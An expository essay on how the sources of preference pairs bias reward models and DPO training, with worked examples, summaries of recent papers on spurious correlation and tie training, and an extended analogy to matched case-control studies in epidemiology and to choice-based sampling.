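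The argument holds only if the sources overlap. If A wrote only correct lists and B only wrong plain answers, every pair would have the same contrast, and the data would determine the sum of the weights on correctness and format but not each weight separately.

Careless filtering can also reintroduce source bias. Suppose a developer deletes every pair in which B won, perhaps because those labels look like mistakes. A's response is then the chosen one in every remaining pair, even though a judge labeled them all. The best score becomes the judge's score plus the log density ratio, so a list again adds the full 4.39, and correctness adds 2.98.

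### A judge who favours one source

The argument holds even if the judge has poor taste. If the judge adds half a point for a list, a well-fitted model gives lists a weight of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's theoretical optimum multiplies that weight by ten, so if the reference model uses lists half the time, the trained model would use them 99% of the time.

A model trained on pairs from a single source would eventually learn the same weight, but fewer of its examples would be informative. When A writes both responses, only 18% of pairs compare a list with a plain answer, versus 82% of mixed pairs. If each source always used the same format, only the mixed pairs would provide any information about the judge's preference for lists.

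A language-model judge might favour text that resembles its own. GPT-4 gave its own responses the highest average score in UltraFeedback, which could reflect favouritism or could mean that GPT-4 wrote the best answers. Telling these explanations apart would require scores for the same content rewritten in another model's style. A different problem arises if the judge knows the authors' names, because the same two texts can then get different labels depending on who wrote them, so the first premise fails and the fitted score averages over the authors.

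### When no score fits the judge

The average loss on a pair of responses $a$ and $b$ splits into two parts. One is the entropy of $w$, the judge's probability of preferring $a$, which reflects the judge's own inconsistency and which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the judge's probability to the model's. Over the whole dataset, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* therefore writes the loss as

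$$\mathcal{L} = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\{a,b\}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(w(a,b)\,\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the model, $Z$ is the share of pairs whose two responses differ, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears, in either order. Fitting the model amounts to projecting the judge's preferences onto the closest set that a score can express.

If one score brings every divergence to zero, the weighting makes no difference. Otherwise, training produces a compromise in which frequent pairs count for more. The sources determine how often each pair appears, so they can affect the result even with unlimited data and an unbiased judge.

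The paper tested this on synthetic preferences that no score could fit exactly, but for which the best compromise score was known. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned score's typical error was 0.07, about as small as in the earlier experiment, where a score did fit the preferences. But the predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 in the earlier experiment. More data had brought the model to the best compromise, but that compromise still differed from the actual preferences.

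Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best Bradley-Terry reward depends on the policy that generated the responses. They attribute this to the reward model scoring one response at a time, which makes each score an implicit comparison with the responses in its training data.

One of their examples, slightly simplified, has a population of three equal groups. The first always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$ and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Overall, each of these preferences wins two thirds of the time, and together they form a circle. Suppose one source always writes $y_2$ and the other writes $y_1$ or $y_3$ equally often. The best-fitting scores put $y_3$ first, $y_2$ 0.69 points lower and $y_1$ another 0.69 points below that. These scores imply that $y_3$ beats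 $y_1$ 80% of the time, although people prefer $y_1$ by two to one. If the first source had always written $y_1$ instead, $y_2$ would have come first, and if it had always written $y_3$, $y_1$ would have come first. The same population therefore produces three different rankings, depending on what the first source writes, and the top response is always the one that people prefer to that source's answer.

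Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this probability doesn't depend on where the responses came from. They acknowledge that with limited models and finite data, it does depend somewhat on the source. Their experiments compared training algorithms on text summarisation and didn't vary the sources.

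It is unclear how often real preferences are circular enough for this to matter. A likelier failure seems to be that the model can't detect what the judge responds to. For example, the original judge looks only at correctness, but a model might be able to detect format and not correctness. Lists win more often than they lose because A does, so the best weight on lists for that model rises from zero to 0.30. If A had written both responses in every pair, the weight would have stayed at zero, since format and correctness are independent within each source. A weight of 0.30 is small next to 4.39, but at $\beta=0.1$ it still raises the share of lists in the theoretical optimum from 50% to 95%.

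With finite data, the choice of pairs matters even when a score fits the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* measures this with connectivity, which is low when the training comparisons barely cover some score differences that matter at test time. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Training on SHP, a set of human-written answers, gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF, even though the HH-RLHF model separated responses by wider margins. SHP had more than four times the connectivity of HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2%. The datasets also differ in topic and in who labelled them, so the results support the point about coverage but don't isolate an effect of source.

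### Traits that accompany quality

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, make the stronger claim that preference training generally puts weight on irrelevant traits even when people's preferences ignore them. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only accompany quality in the training data. They study DPO on a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features, and assume score differences are small enough that they can solve for the optimum exactly.

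With one feature of each kind, let $c$ be the chosen response's causal feature minus the rejected one's, and $s$ the same difference for the spurious feature. Their solution for the weight that training adds to the spurious feature reduces to

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[cs]^2}$$

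The two terms in the numerator are the two channels in their analysis. The first, mean spurious bias, is nonzero when the trait is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The second, causal-spurious leakage, is nonzero when the trait and quality tend to differ together within a pair, so training gives one some of the weight that belongs to the other. Pairing a better source with a worse one can easily create both. In the running example, with the original judge, $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is 0.12 and $\mathbb{E}[cs]$ is 0.16.

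By their theorem, $\theta_s$ is "generically" nonzero if either channel is open, meaning it is zero only when the two terms cancel. This doesn't refute the argument for judged pairs, because an ideal judge produces exactly this cancellation. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with weight $\theta^\dagger$ on quality and none on the trait, then for small score differences $\mathbb{E}[c] = \tfrac12\theta^\dagger\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[s] = \tfrac12\theta^\dagger\,\mathbb{E}[cs]$. Substituting these makes the numerator zero. In the running example, both terms equal 0.054.

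The theorem doesn't contradict the ideal case, but it shows that almost any departure from it leaves some weight on the trait. For example, the judge might slightly prefer lists, or the model might detect correctness poorly. In some of the paper's linear simulations, the simulated annotator's preferences did depend on the spurious features, so a model that learned them there was fitting its labels correctly.

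If a reward model learns to put weight on a spurious trait, more data of the same kind won't remove it. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift term, which remains because even a model trained on unlimited data would learn the spurious weight. The shift term does harm only if the relation between the trait and quality changes after training, as it usually does with mixed-source data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons between GPT-4's answers and a weaker model's may later have to rank several samples from one model, where sounding like GPT-4 no longer indicates that a stronger model wrote the answer.

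They also trained a small neural network on simulated preferences and tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This was a hard setup, though, because the causal features gave the network only a noisy measure of quality, while one spurious feature tracked quality far more precisely. Relying on that feature was the best way to predict the labels, much as relying on lists was for the model that couldn't detect correctness.

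### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, and randomly marking one response in each pair as chosen. The loss function stays the same. Each response wins half the time, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Since the responses don't differ in quality, the model can only make their scores equal by putting less weight on whatever else differs.

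Under some regularity conditions, they prove how far the spurious weights must fall. If ties make up a fraction $t$ of the data, and the variance of the spurious differences is $k$ times as large in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t) + tk}$$

of their former size. With 30% ties and $k = 5$, that is about a third.

Discarding ties can create the problem even when both the judge and the model recognise quality perfectly. Suppose the judge in the running example always picks a correct answer over a wrong one, and the developer drops every pair where both answers are correct or both are wrong. The best weight on lists then starts at 0.95 and falls as the weight on correctness grows, but never below 0.48. If the developer instead keeps the ties and labels them at random, the best weight on lists falls to zero in the long run. Argilla's rescoring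 of orca_dpo_pairs found about 4,000 ties, which could have been used this way if the scores were reliable.

For a test on a language model, Moya and colleagues generated descriptions of pairs of hotels and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to pick the better one. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and several other attributes were irrelevant but almost perfectly correlated with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The researchers then measured accuracy with that correlation intact, removed and reversed:

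| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties that differ strongly in irrelevant attributes | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties whose irrelevant attributes still follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

In a separate sweep, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, and making them 50% raised it by 22.3 points.

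The runs with ties used more data, which could explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the last two rows have the same number of ties and differ by 10 points under reversal. But even the less informative ties improved results by almost 13 points over ordinary training, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a strong contrast in the irrelevant attributes. The experiment also doesn't closely match source bias. The hotels were in the prompt and the model only had to choose between them, so the chosen and rejected responses had no differences in writing style for it to learn.

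Tie training doesn't require anyone to know which trait to correct for, even if it works only by weakening a correlation in the dataset. It works as long as some of the ties differ in the unwanted trait, whether or not anyone has thought of that trait. One could instead collect pairs in which the better response has less of the trait, but that requires identifying the trait first. Too many such pairs would also teach the model to avoid the trait, whereas ties only push its weight to zero.

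The more serious difficulty is finding responses that are equally good. Suppose a quick judge labels the ordinary pairs and sometimes mistakes polish for quality. A slower, more careful judge could identify ties that differ in polish, and training on them would reduce the weight the model puts on polish. But if the careful judge makes the same mistake, it may label a polished bad answer and a plain good one a tie, and random labels on that pair reduce the weight on quality too. Tie training can't correct an error that the best available judge shares, including, in mixed-source data, any preference for one of the sources.

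### What reward models memorise

The theory so far mostly concerns the optimum with unlimited data. A reward model trained on a finite dataset can also memorise individual pairs, and Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated which ones. They trained 25 copies of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of a dataset, with every preference pair in 20 of the subsets. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that the copies trained on it rank it correctly, minus the average for the copies that weren't. A high value means that the model could rank the pair correctly only after training on it.

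The researchers used two datasets of human judgements. In PRISM, with about 57,900 pairs, people compared responses from up to 21 models on the first turn of a conversation and responses from a single model on later turns. In COMMUNITY, with about 137,000 pairs, one model wrote all four responses on each turn. For each pair, the researchers measured how the responses differed on 84 features, such as length, politeness and compliance, and added any available information about the user and the models. They then trained a small network to predict memorisation from these inputs, and used a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed.

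In PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the responses was among the strongest predictors. The reward models consistently preferred some models' responses to others'. They often misranked pairs in which a generally preferred model's response had lost, but did so much less often when they had trained on the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models associate a model's style with being preferred, and memorise the exceptions. Similarly, the reward models favoured longer responses by default and memorised pairs in which the shorter one had won.

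This is consistent with judged pairs from mixed sources still teaching a model to recognise sources, but it doesn't prove it, because the models that the reward models scored higher were also broadly the ones people preferred. A reward model that judged only quality would also score the better models higher, and it would do worse on pairs where they lost because those labels would be surprising on quality alone. Separating the two explanations would require changing a response's style without changing its quality. Verhoeven and colleagues say that their results are associations, not causal estimates. The estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair, and the feature network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY.

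COMMUNITY uses one model for every response, which rules out differences between response models as a shortcut, but a reward model can still learn patterns that depend on who wrote the prompts and made the choices. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, and took the recruitment wave to be the main difference.

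## Preference pairs as matched case-control data

Epidemiologists have worried for much longer than machine-learning researchers about how the selection of data can determine what an analysis finds. They usually study rare diseases with case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of a sample of people who have the disease (the cases) with those of a sample who don't (the controls). A preference dataset likewise contains a sample of chosen responses and a sample of rejected ones, and a model trained on it learns which features distinguish them. With one control per case, the two fields minimise the same loss, so many of the epidemiologists' rules for choosing controls also apply to choosing rejected responses.

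### Why sampling by outcome works

Few people develop any one disease in a given year. Cornfield explained in 1956 that a study that follows healthy people until some fall ill therefore has to cover large numbers, usually for several years. Starting with people who are already ill is quicker. For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill asked twenty London hospitals to report every patient admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum.

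Critics objected that comparing the histories of ill and well people gives no information about disease rates. Cornfield had answered them in 1951, as Breslow recounts in *Case-Control Studies*, a handbook chapter. Suppose a population has $a$ smokers and $b$ non-smokers who are ill, and $c$ smokers and $d$ non-smokers who are well. Then

$$\frac{a/c}{b/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

The left side compares the odds of illness for smokers and non-smokers, which is what the investigator wants to know. The right side compares the odds of smoking for ill and well people, which the investigator can estimate from two separate samples. Both sides equal the odds ratio. If the study includes every ill person but only one well person in a thousand, $c$ and $d$ shrink by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. When the disease is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the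 two risks.

Breslow reproduces figures that Doll and Hill published in 1952 for men aged 45 to 64 in Greater London. Among the cases, 129 had smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day and 2 had not smoked. Among the controls, the numbers were 119 and 38. The odds ratio is $(129 \times 38)/(2 \times 119)$, or about 21.

The same reasoning works with many exposures at once. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of illness are a constant plus a weighted sum of the exposures, and the weight of a yes-or-no exposure is its log odds ratio. Sampling by outcome changes only the constant. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that fitting the ordinary model as if the data came from a forward-looking study still gives valid odds ratios and standard errors.

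### From matched pairs to the Bradley-Terry loss

Investigators often match each case with a control who is similar in some respects. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, use a study of 63 women with endometrial cancer in a retirement community near Los Angeles. Each control had to be living in the community when the case was diagnosed, and had to have been born within a year of her, have the same marital status, and have lived there about as long. Controls also had to have a uterus, since a woman without one can't become a case.

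Let $z$ be the list of a person's exposures, $\gamma$ the list of their log odds ratios, and $\alpha_i$ a constant for everything that the members of pair $i$ share. The odds of illness for someone in that pair are $e^{\alpha_i + \gamma\cdot z}$. Given that exactly one of the two is ill, the probability that it is the actual case is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+\gamma\cdot z_i^{\text{case}}}}{e^{\alpha_i+\gamma\cdot z_i^{\text{case}}}+e^{\alpha_i+\gamma\cdot z_i^{\text{control}}}} = \sigma\big(\gamma\cdot(z_i^{\text{case}}-z_i^{\text{control}})\big)$$

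The constant cancels. Multiplying over all pairs gives the matched-pair likelihood:

$$L(\gamma)=\prod_{i}\sigma\big(\gamma\cdot(z_i^{\text{case}}-z_i^{\text{control}})\big)$$

Let $z(x,y)$ list the features of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let the score be $r(x,y)=\gamma\cdot z(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this likelihood, averaged over pairs. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn its own features, but the loss has the same form.

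Statisticians call this method conditional logistic regression. Breslow and Day (1980) point out in another chapter of the same book, *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, that standard software can fit it. Each pair is entered as a single observation, with the differences in exposure as predictors, no constant term and the outcome always set to 1. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets up the Bradley-Terry model in much the same way, using a vector with 1 for one item and −1 for the other.

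| Matched case-control study | Preference dataset |
|---|---|
| Matched set | Prompt |
| Case | Chosen response |
| Control | Rejected response |
| Exposures | Features of the response |
| Log odds ratio of an exposure | Weight of a feature in the score |
| Constant shared by the matched set | The amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt |
| Several controls for one case | Several rejected responses to one prompt |

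A study can't estimate the effect of anything it matched on, so the Los Angeles data can't be used to estimate whether marital status affects the risk of cancer, or preference pairs whether one prompt is better than another. But the effect of an exposure can still vary between matched sets. With one control per case, a history of gall-bladder disease had an odds ratio of 7 among women under 70 and 1.5 among older women, although the numbers were so small that chance could easily explain the difference. Similarly, a reward model can learn that lists help in recipes but hurt in letters of condolence.

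The analysis has to account for the pairing. *Causal Diagrams* explains that matching in a case-control study doesn't remove confounding by itself, and may introduce a bias that the analysis has to remove. In *Thrombosis after Travel*, for example, the controls were the patients' partners. Partners tend to travel together, so an analysis that ignored the matching would have made travel look safer than it is.

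Suppose that on half the prompts, 80% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones use lists, and on the other half the rates are 50% and 20%. The odds ratio is 4 on both kinds of prompt, and the paired analysis, which conditions on each pair as the Bradley-Terry loss does, gives that value. A classifier that looks at single responses and ignores the prompts would give an estimate of only 3.4. An ordinary logistic regression that fits a separate constant for every prompt would give 16, because, as Breslow and Day show, this method squares the odds ratio when each set has one case and one control.

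Each extra control per case adds less information than the one before. For an odds ratio near 1, $M$ controls per case provide $M/(M+1)$ of the information that unlimited controls would, so one control gives 50% and four give 80%. Using all four controls for each Los Angeles case changed the odds ratio for oestrogen use from 9.7 to 8.0 and narrowed the approximate 95% interval from 2.8–39.7 to 3.3–19.9. Several rejected responses per prompt should help in the same way if they come from a suitable source, but otherwise they would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

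### Counting discordant pairs

With a single yes-or-no exposure, the matched analysis can be done by hand. If both members of a pair had the exposure, or neither did, the pair contributes nothing because the difference is zero. The odds ratio comes from the remaining, discordant pairs. It is the number in which only the case had the exposure divided by the number in which only the control did. In the Los Angeles study with one control per case, 31 pairs were excluded because their members matched on oestrogen use. Only the case had used oestrogen in 29 of the remaining pairs, and only the control had in 3, which gives the odds ratio of 9.7.

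The earlier example of lists and correctness can be recounted this way. Source A wrote every chosen response and source B every rejected one. In 1,000 pairs, the expected numbers are:

| Feature | Both responses | Chosen only | Rejected only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list | 90 | 810 | 10 | 90 | 81 |
| Is correct | 480 | 320 | 120 | 80 | 2.67 |

The logarithms of these odds ratios are 4.39 and 0.98, the same weights that the density ratio gave. The variance of a log odds ratio is roughly one over the first discordant count plus one over the second, so the 95% intervals for the odds ratios are 43 to 151 for lists and 2.2 to 3.3 for correctness. The estimate for lists depends heavily on ten pairs. If a developer deleted those ten as apparent mistakes, the best weight on lists would become infinite.

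Simple counting works here because format and correctness are independent within each source. When features are related, an investigator can count only the pairs that agree on one feature and compare them on the other, but this discards a lot of data. Of the 1,000 pairs, only 180 have the same format on both sides, and only about 79 of those differ in correctness. Breslow and Day lost pairs in the same way when they held hypertension constant to study gall-bladder disease. Their useful pairs fell from 18 to 8 and gave an odds ratio of 7.0, whereas a regression on both exposures gave 2.65. The regression used more of the pairs but assumed that the two effects multiply. A reward model relies on assumptions of this kind whenever it separates quality from style in pairs that differ in both.

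### The study base and selection bias

A control should be someone who would have entered the study as a case if they had fallen ill. Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues call this the study-base principle in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (1992). The study base is the population that produced the cases, and the controls should show how common an exposure is in that population. The corresponding test for preference data is whether a rejected response would have been chosen if it had been better.

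UltraFeedback's responses pass because the highest score wins, whichever model wrote the response. Those in orca_dpo_pairs fail because even a perfect answer from LLaMA-13B would have been rejected. Wacholder and colleagues describe a related condition called reciprocity, which requires that if person A serves as a control for person B, B would have served as a control for A had their outcomes been reversed. A judge-labelled pair meets this condition if it would stay in the dataset whichever response won.

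Source-labelled pairs resemble a study that takes its cases from one hospital and its controls from another. If the first hospital serves a mining town and the second a farming district, mining will look like a cause of almost any disease, even if the patients are matched on age. Matching responses on the prompt likewise doesn't remove the differences between their sources. Source-labelled data is worse than such a study because nobody judged the responses before labelling them. It is as if everyone in the first hospital were counted as ill and everyone in the second as healthy, without an examination. Argilla later rescored orca_dpo_pairs and confirmed the original labels in only a little over half of the pairs.

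Breslow gives a formula for the damage. Let $f$ be the fraction of each group that enters the study. Then

$$\text{observed odds ratio} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{f_{\text{ill, exposed}}\; f_{\text{well, unexposed}}}{f_{\text{ill, unexposed}}\; f_{\text{well, exposed}}}$$

Sampling cases at a different rate from controls does no harm, because the rates cancel. The trouble starts when the sampling rate depends on exposure and outcome together. If exposed people are twice as likely as unexposed people to become controls, the observed odds ratio is half the true one. (Breslow's text has it doubling, but the formula gives half.)

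Suppose source A wrote both responses in every pair, and a judge chose between them only on correctness. If 90% of the responses on each side are lists, the odds ratio for lists is 1. If the rejected responses are then replaced with source B's, of which only 10% are lists, the odds of a list on the rejected side fall from 9 to 1/9 and the odds ratio rises to 81. The judge's taste and the chosen responses are the same as before.

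Exclusion rules can do similar damage. Wacholder and colleagues consider any exclusion valid if it applies equally to cases and controls, because it only narrows the study base. They criticise a design that excluded people who had moved house from the controls but not from the cases. A developer who removes refusals or very long answers only from the chosen responses makes the same mistake.

Hospitals also create a selection bias that Berkson described in 1946. According to *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*, people with several diseases are more common in hospital than outside it, and patients are more likely than other people to have had the exposure under study, so a comparison with other patients can mislead. Wacholder, Chatterjee and Hartge (2002), in *Joint Effect of Genes and Environment Distorted by Selection Biases*, add that the estimate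 is biased if the exposure causes or prevents the disease that brought the controls to hospital. For example, comparing lung cancer patients with bronchitis patients would make smoking look less dangerous than it is.

In more recent terminology, hospital admission is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that restricting a sample to hospital patients can create a negative association between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. If either of two conditions can put someone in hospital, a patient who lacks one is more likely to have the other.

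Filtering responses for quality can make unrelated traits correlated, just as selecting patients by hospital admission can. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and, independently, half are polished, and a filter discards those that are neither. Every plain response that survives is correct, but only half of the polished ones are. If a judge then compares random pairs of survivors on correctness alone and breaks ties at random, a plain response beats a polished one three times out of four. A reward model that recognises polish more easily than correctness will learn to penalise polish. The association holds among the filtered responses, but not among the unfiltered ones the model later scores.

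### Confounding and overmatching

Confounding occurs when a third factor causes the disease and is also associated with the exposure. *General Considerations for the Analysis of Case-Control Studies*, another of Breslow and Day's chapters, distinguishes it from selection bias by its origin. Confounding exists in the population and would also appear in a forward-looking study, whereas selection bias comes from how the investigator assembled the sample.

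The earlier best-of-two example shows confounding without selection bias. The odds ratio for lists was about 1.3 overall but 1 among equally good answers. The association came from how the model writes, not from how the pairs were chosen.

Source-labelled data can also be described as confounded by source, since the source affects both the features and the label. The usual remedy is to compare chosen and rejected responses from the same source, which is impossible here because each source supplies only one kind. Judge-labelled pairs from mixed sources allow this comparison if each source has both chosen and rejected responses.

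Wacholder and colleagues' deconfounding principle is that confounding shouldn't distort the estimate. Investigators can adjust for measured confounders, so they should choose controls mainly to minimize variation in the unmeasured ones. A sibling, for instance, makes a good control when genes might matter. Matching on the prompt similarly controls for topic, difficulty and the user's tone, without anyone having to list them. Two samples from one model are closer to siblings, since they also share most of the model's tendencies.

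Adjustment works poorly when the investigator measures the real cause badly. Breslow and Day construct a case in which an exposure has an odds ratio of 100 and a second factor, correlated with it, has no effect of its own. If investigators misclassify the exposure in a tenth of the records, its adjusted odds ratio falls to 9 and the second factor's rises from 1 to 9. This old result isn't specific to neural networks, but it helps explain why a reward model that detects correctness only partly also gives weight to features that accompany it.

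Closer matching isn't always better, though. Breslow and Day give the example of chronic cough, which is caused by smoking and often precedes a lung cancer diagnosis. A study that matched cases and controls on chronic cough might find almost no association between smoking and cancer, because the matching would remove much of the effect being studied. A developer who pairs responses of equal length to prevent a preference for long answers risks this harmful form of overmatching. If users like an answer because it explains more, and explaining more takes more words, the matched pairs will understate the value of explanation.

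A milder form of overmatching only wastes data, because few pairs differ in the exposure under study when cases and controls are too alike. If a model answers an easy prompt correctly 99% of the time, only about 2% of its same-source pairs differ in correctness, compared with half on a prompt it answers correctly half the time. Edited pairs are an extreme case, because a model can learn a lot from them about the inserted error but almost nothing about other kinds of quality. Wacholder and colleagues treat this as a conflict between controlling confounding and efficiency, the principle of learning as much as possible for the time and money spent.

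### Comparable accuracy

Their remaining principle is that an investigator should measure exposures equally well in cases and controls. People newly diagnosed with cancer may search their memories harder than healthy people do, so a study can find an exposure more often among the cases even if it was equally common in both groups.

Training uses the text of a response directly, so errors in the record come from whatever processed the text. Suppose both sources end half of their answers with a summary sentence, but the pipeline cuts off long responses on the rejected side and removes 40% of those sentences. The summary then appears in 50% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, an odds ratio of 2.3, even though both sources write summaries equally often. The blank space at the start of the rejected Ajax response may be this kind of artefact, or LLaMA-13B may tend to produce it.

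Equal accuracy in cases and controls can give a worse estimate than unequal accuracy. Wacholder and colleagues give an example in which the true odds ratio is 6. If the study misclassifies 20% of the cases and none of the controls, the observed ratio is 3.2. If it misclassifies 20% of both, the observed ratio is 2.7. They still defend the principle of equal accuracy, because unequal errors can create an association where none exists, while equal errors usually only weaken a real one.

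Misjudging features weakens odds ratios in preference data too, and some features are much harder to recognise than others. If a model misjudges correctness 20% of the time for both chosen and rejected responses in the lists-and-correctness pairs, the odds ratio for correctness falls from 2.67 to 1.67. The odds ratio for lists stays at 81 because lists are easy to recognise.

### What a second control group can reveal

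Because investigators can rarely be sure that their controls are suitable, many have used two kinds, such as hospital patients and people from the general population. Breslow and Day expect recall and selection biases to differ between the two groups, so a difference between the results should indicate how large the biases are. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, a study of obesity, diabetes and torn shoulder tendons, recommends using several types of control for the same purpose.

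The preference-data version keeps the prompts and the chosen responses and changes the source of the rejected ones. Suppose A still writes all the chosen responses, with 80% correct and 90% lists, and three different models take turns as the rejected source:

| Rejected source | Correct | Uses lists | Odds ratio for correctness | Odds ratio for lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 10% | 2.67 | 81 |
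| C | 60% | 85% | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| D | 75% | 10% | 1.33 | 81 |

The odds ratio for lists depends on which model wrote the rejected responses. It is the same for B and D but different for C, so a researcher who used only B and D might conclude that lists are a robust sign of quality. But a change between sources isn't enough to identify a feature as style, since the weight on correctness also changes when D replaces B. To interpret the comparison, a researcher needs to know something about how the models that wrote the rejected responses differ. Ideally, those models would be equal in quality but have different styles.

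Rosenbaum (1987), in *The Role of a Second Control Group in an Observational Study*, reached a similar general conclusion, that the value of a second control group depends on what the investigator already knows about possible biases. At best, the investigator can use two groups to test whether the usual adjustments are sufficient, and to bound the true effect when they aren't. At worst, the second group is of little use. Rosenbaum (2023), in *A second evidence factor for a second control group*, adds that the two groups may differ significantly but by too little to overturn the finding, or may agree without making the evidence much stronger.

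When all the chosen responses come from one source, A, varying the rejected source can't expose a habit that A has and all the rejected models lack. Subtracting the log odds ratio for lists against C from the one against B cancels A and leaves only the contrast between B and C. If A often uses a phrase that no other model uses, the phrase will look like a mark of quality whichever model supplies the rejected responses. The obvious remedy is to include rejected responses from A itself, which requires a judge to decide which of A's responses are worse.

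Mixing the rejected sources is a weaker remedy. Breslow reports a standard recommendation that hospital studies choose controls with a variety of diagnoses, so that no single unsuitable diagnosis ruins the study. If half of the rejected responses came from B and half from C, the odds ratio for lists would fall from 81 to about 10, but lists would still count for much more than correctness.

### Where the analogy fails

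Whether a response is chosen or rejected depends on the response it is paired with, whereas a person has lung cancer or doesn't regardless of who the control is. The same response can win against a weak partner and lose against a strong one. Breslow notes that a control may later become a case, but this happens only if that person falls ill. Preferences are also sometimes cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which cannot happen with disease status.

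Preference pairs therefore contain no equivalent of an absolute risk. Doll and Hill could combine their samples with official figures for Greater London, which had 937,000 men in the age group and 1,474 lung cancer deaths among them each year. They estimated that each year lung cancer killed 0.14 in every 1,000 non-smokers and 2.95 in every 1,000 men who smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day. No outside statistic could convert preference scores into absolute quality in this way, because no fixed share of all responses is "chosen". Measuring absolute quality would require rating the responses individually.

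The timing can also differ. A case-control study starts from the outcome and looks back, whereas a judge sees a pair before deciding the outcome, which is closer to a forward-looking study. This difference doesn't change the loss, since Breslow and Day show that the conditional likelihood is identical for both. Source-labelled pairs fit the case-control design better than judged pairs do, because they consist of two separate samples and are labelled before anyone looks at the features. Cornfield's argument applies fully to them, but their cases share an author, source A. Developers therefore use a sound case-control study of authorship as if it were a study of quality.

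Epidemiologists also find strong associations somewhat reassuring. Breslow and Day observe that only a strong bias can produce a relative risk above 2. They find it persuasive that seven of eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer had been exposed before birth to the drug diethylstilboestrol, while none of 32 controls had. This reasoning assumes that cases and controls are otherwise broadly similar. Two language models can differ far more than the patients of two hospitals, so a large odds ratio is much weaker evidence in source-labelled data. For example, even the rare stock phrase discussed earlier has an odds ratio of about 100.

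## Correcting for how the pairs were sampled

Econometricians who study people's choices often work with samples that are biased in a known way, and they have formulas for correcting the estimates. Two of these formulas also apply to preference pairs. Both depend on how likely a pair was to enter the dataset given which response won, and neither can recover response quality when source alone determined the label.

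### Sampling by the choice people made

Choice-based sampling is the econometricians' name for a case-control design in which the outcome is a person's choice instead of a disease, as Hosek (1979) explains in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*. The usual reason for using it is again that the outcome of interest is rare, as Imbens (1992) notes in *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models*. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset with one entry for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, in which only 1,042 of 303,814 entries are wars. An investigator who records every war and a small random sample of the peaceful entries can save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data, but wars then make up far too large a share of the sample.

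Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, introduced a simple remedy, which is to weight each observation by how under-represented its outcome is. In the notation of choicer's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, the guide to a software package for choice models, the weight for outcome $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{Q_j}{H_j}$$

where $Q_j$ is the share of the population with that outcome and $H_j$ is its share of the sample.

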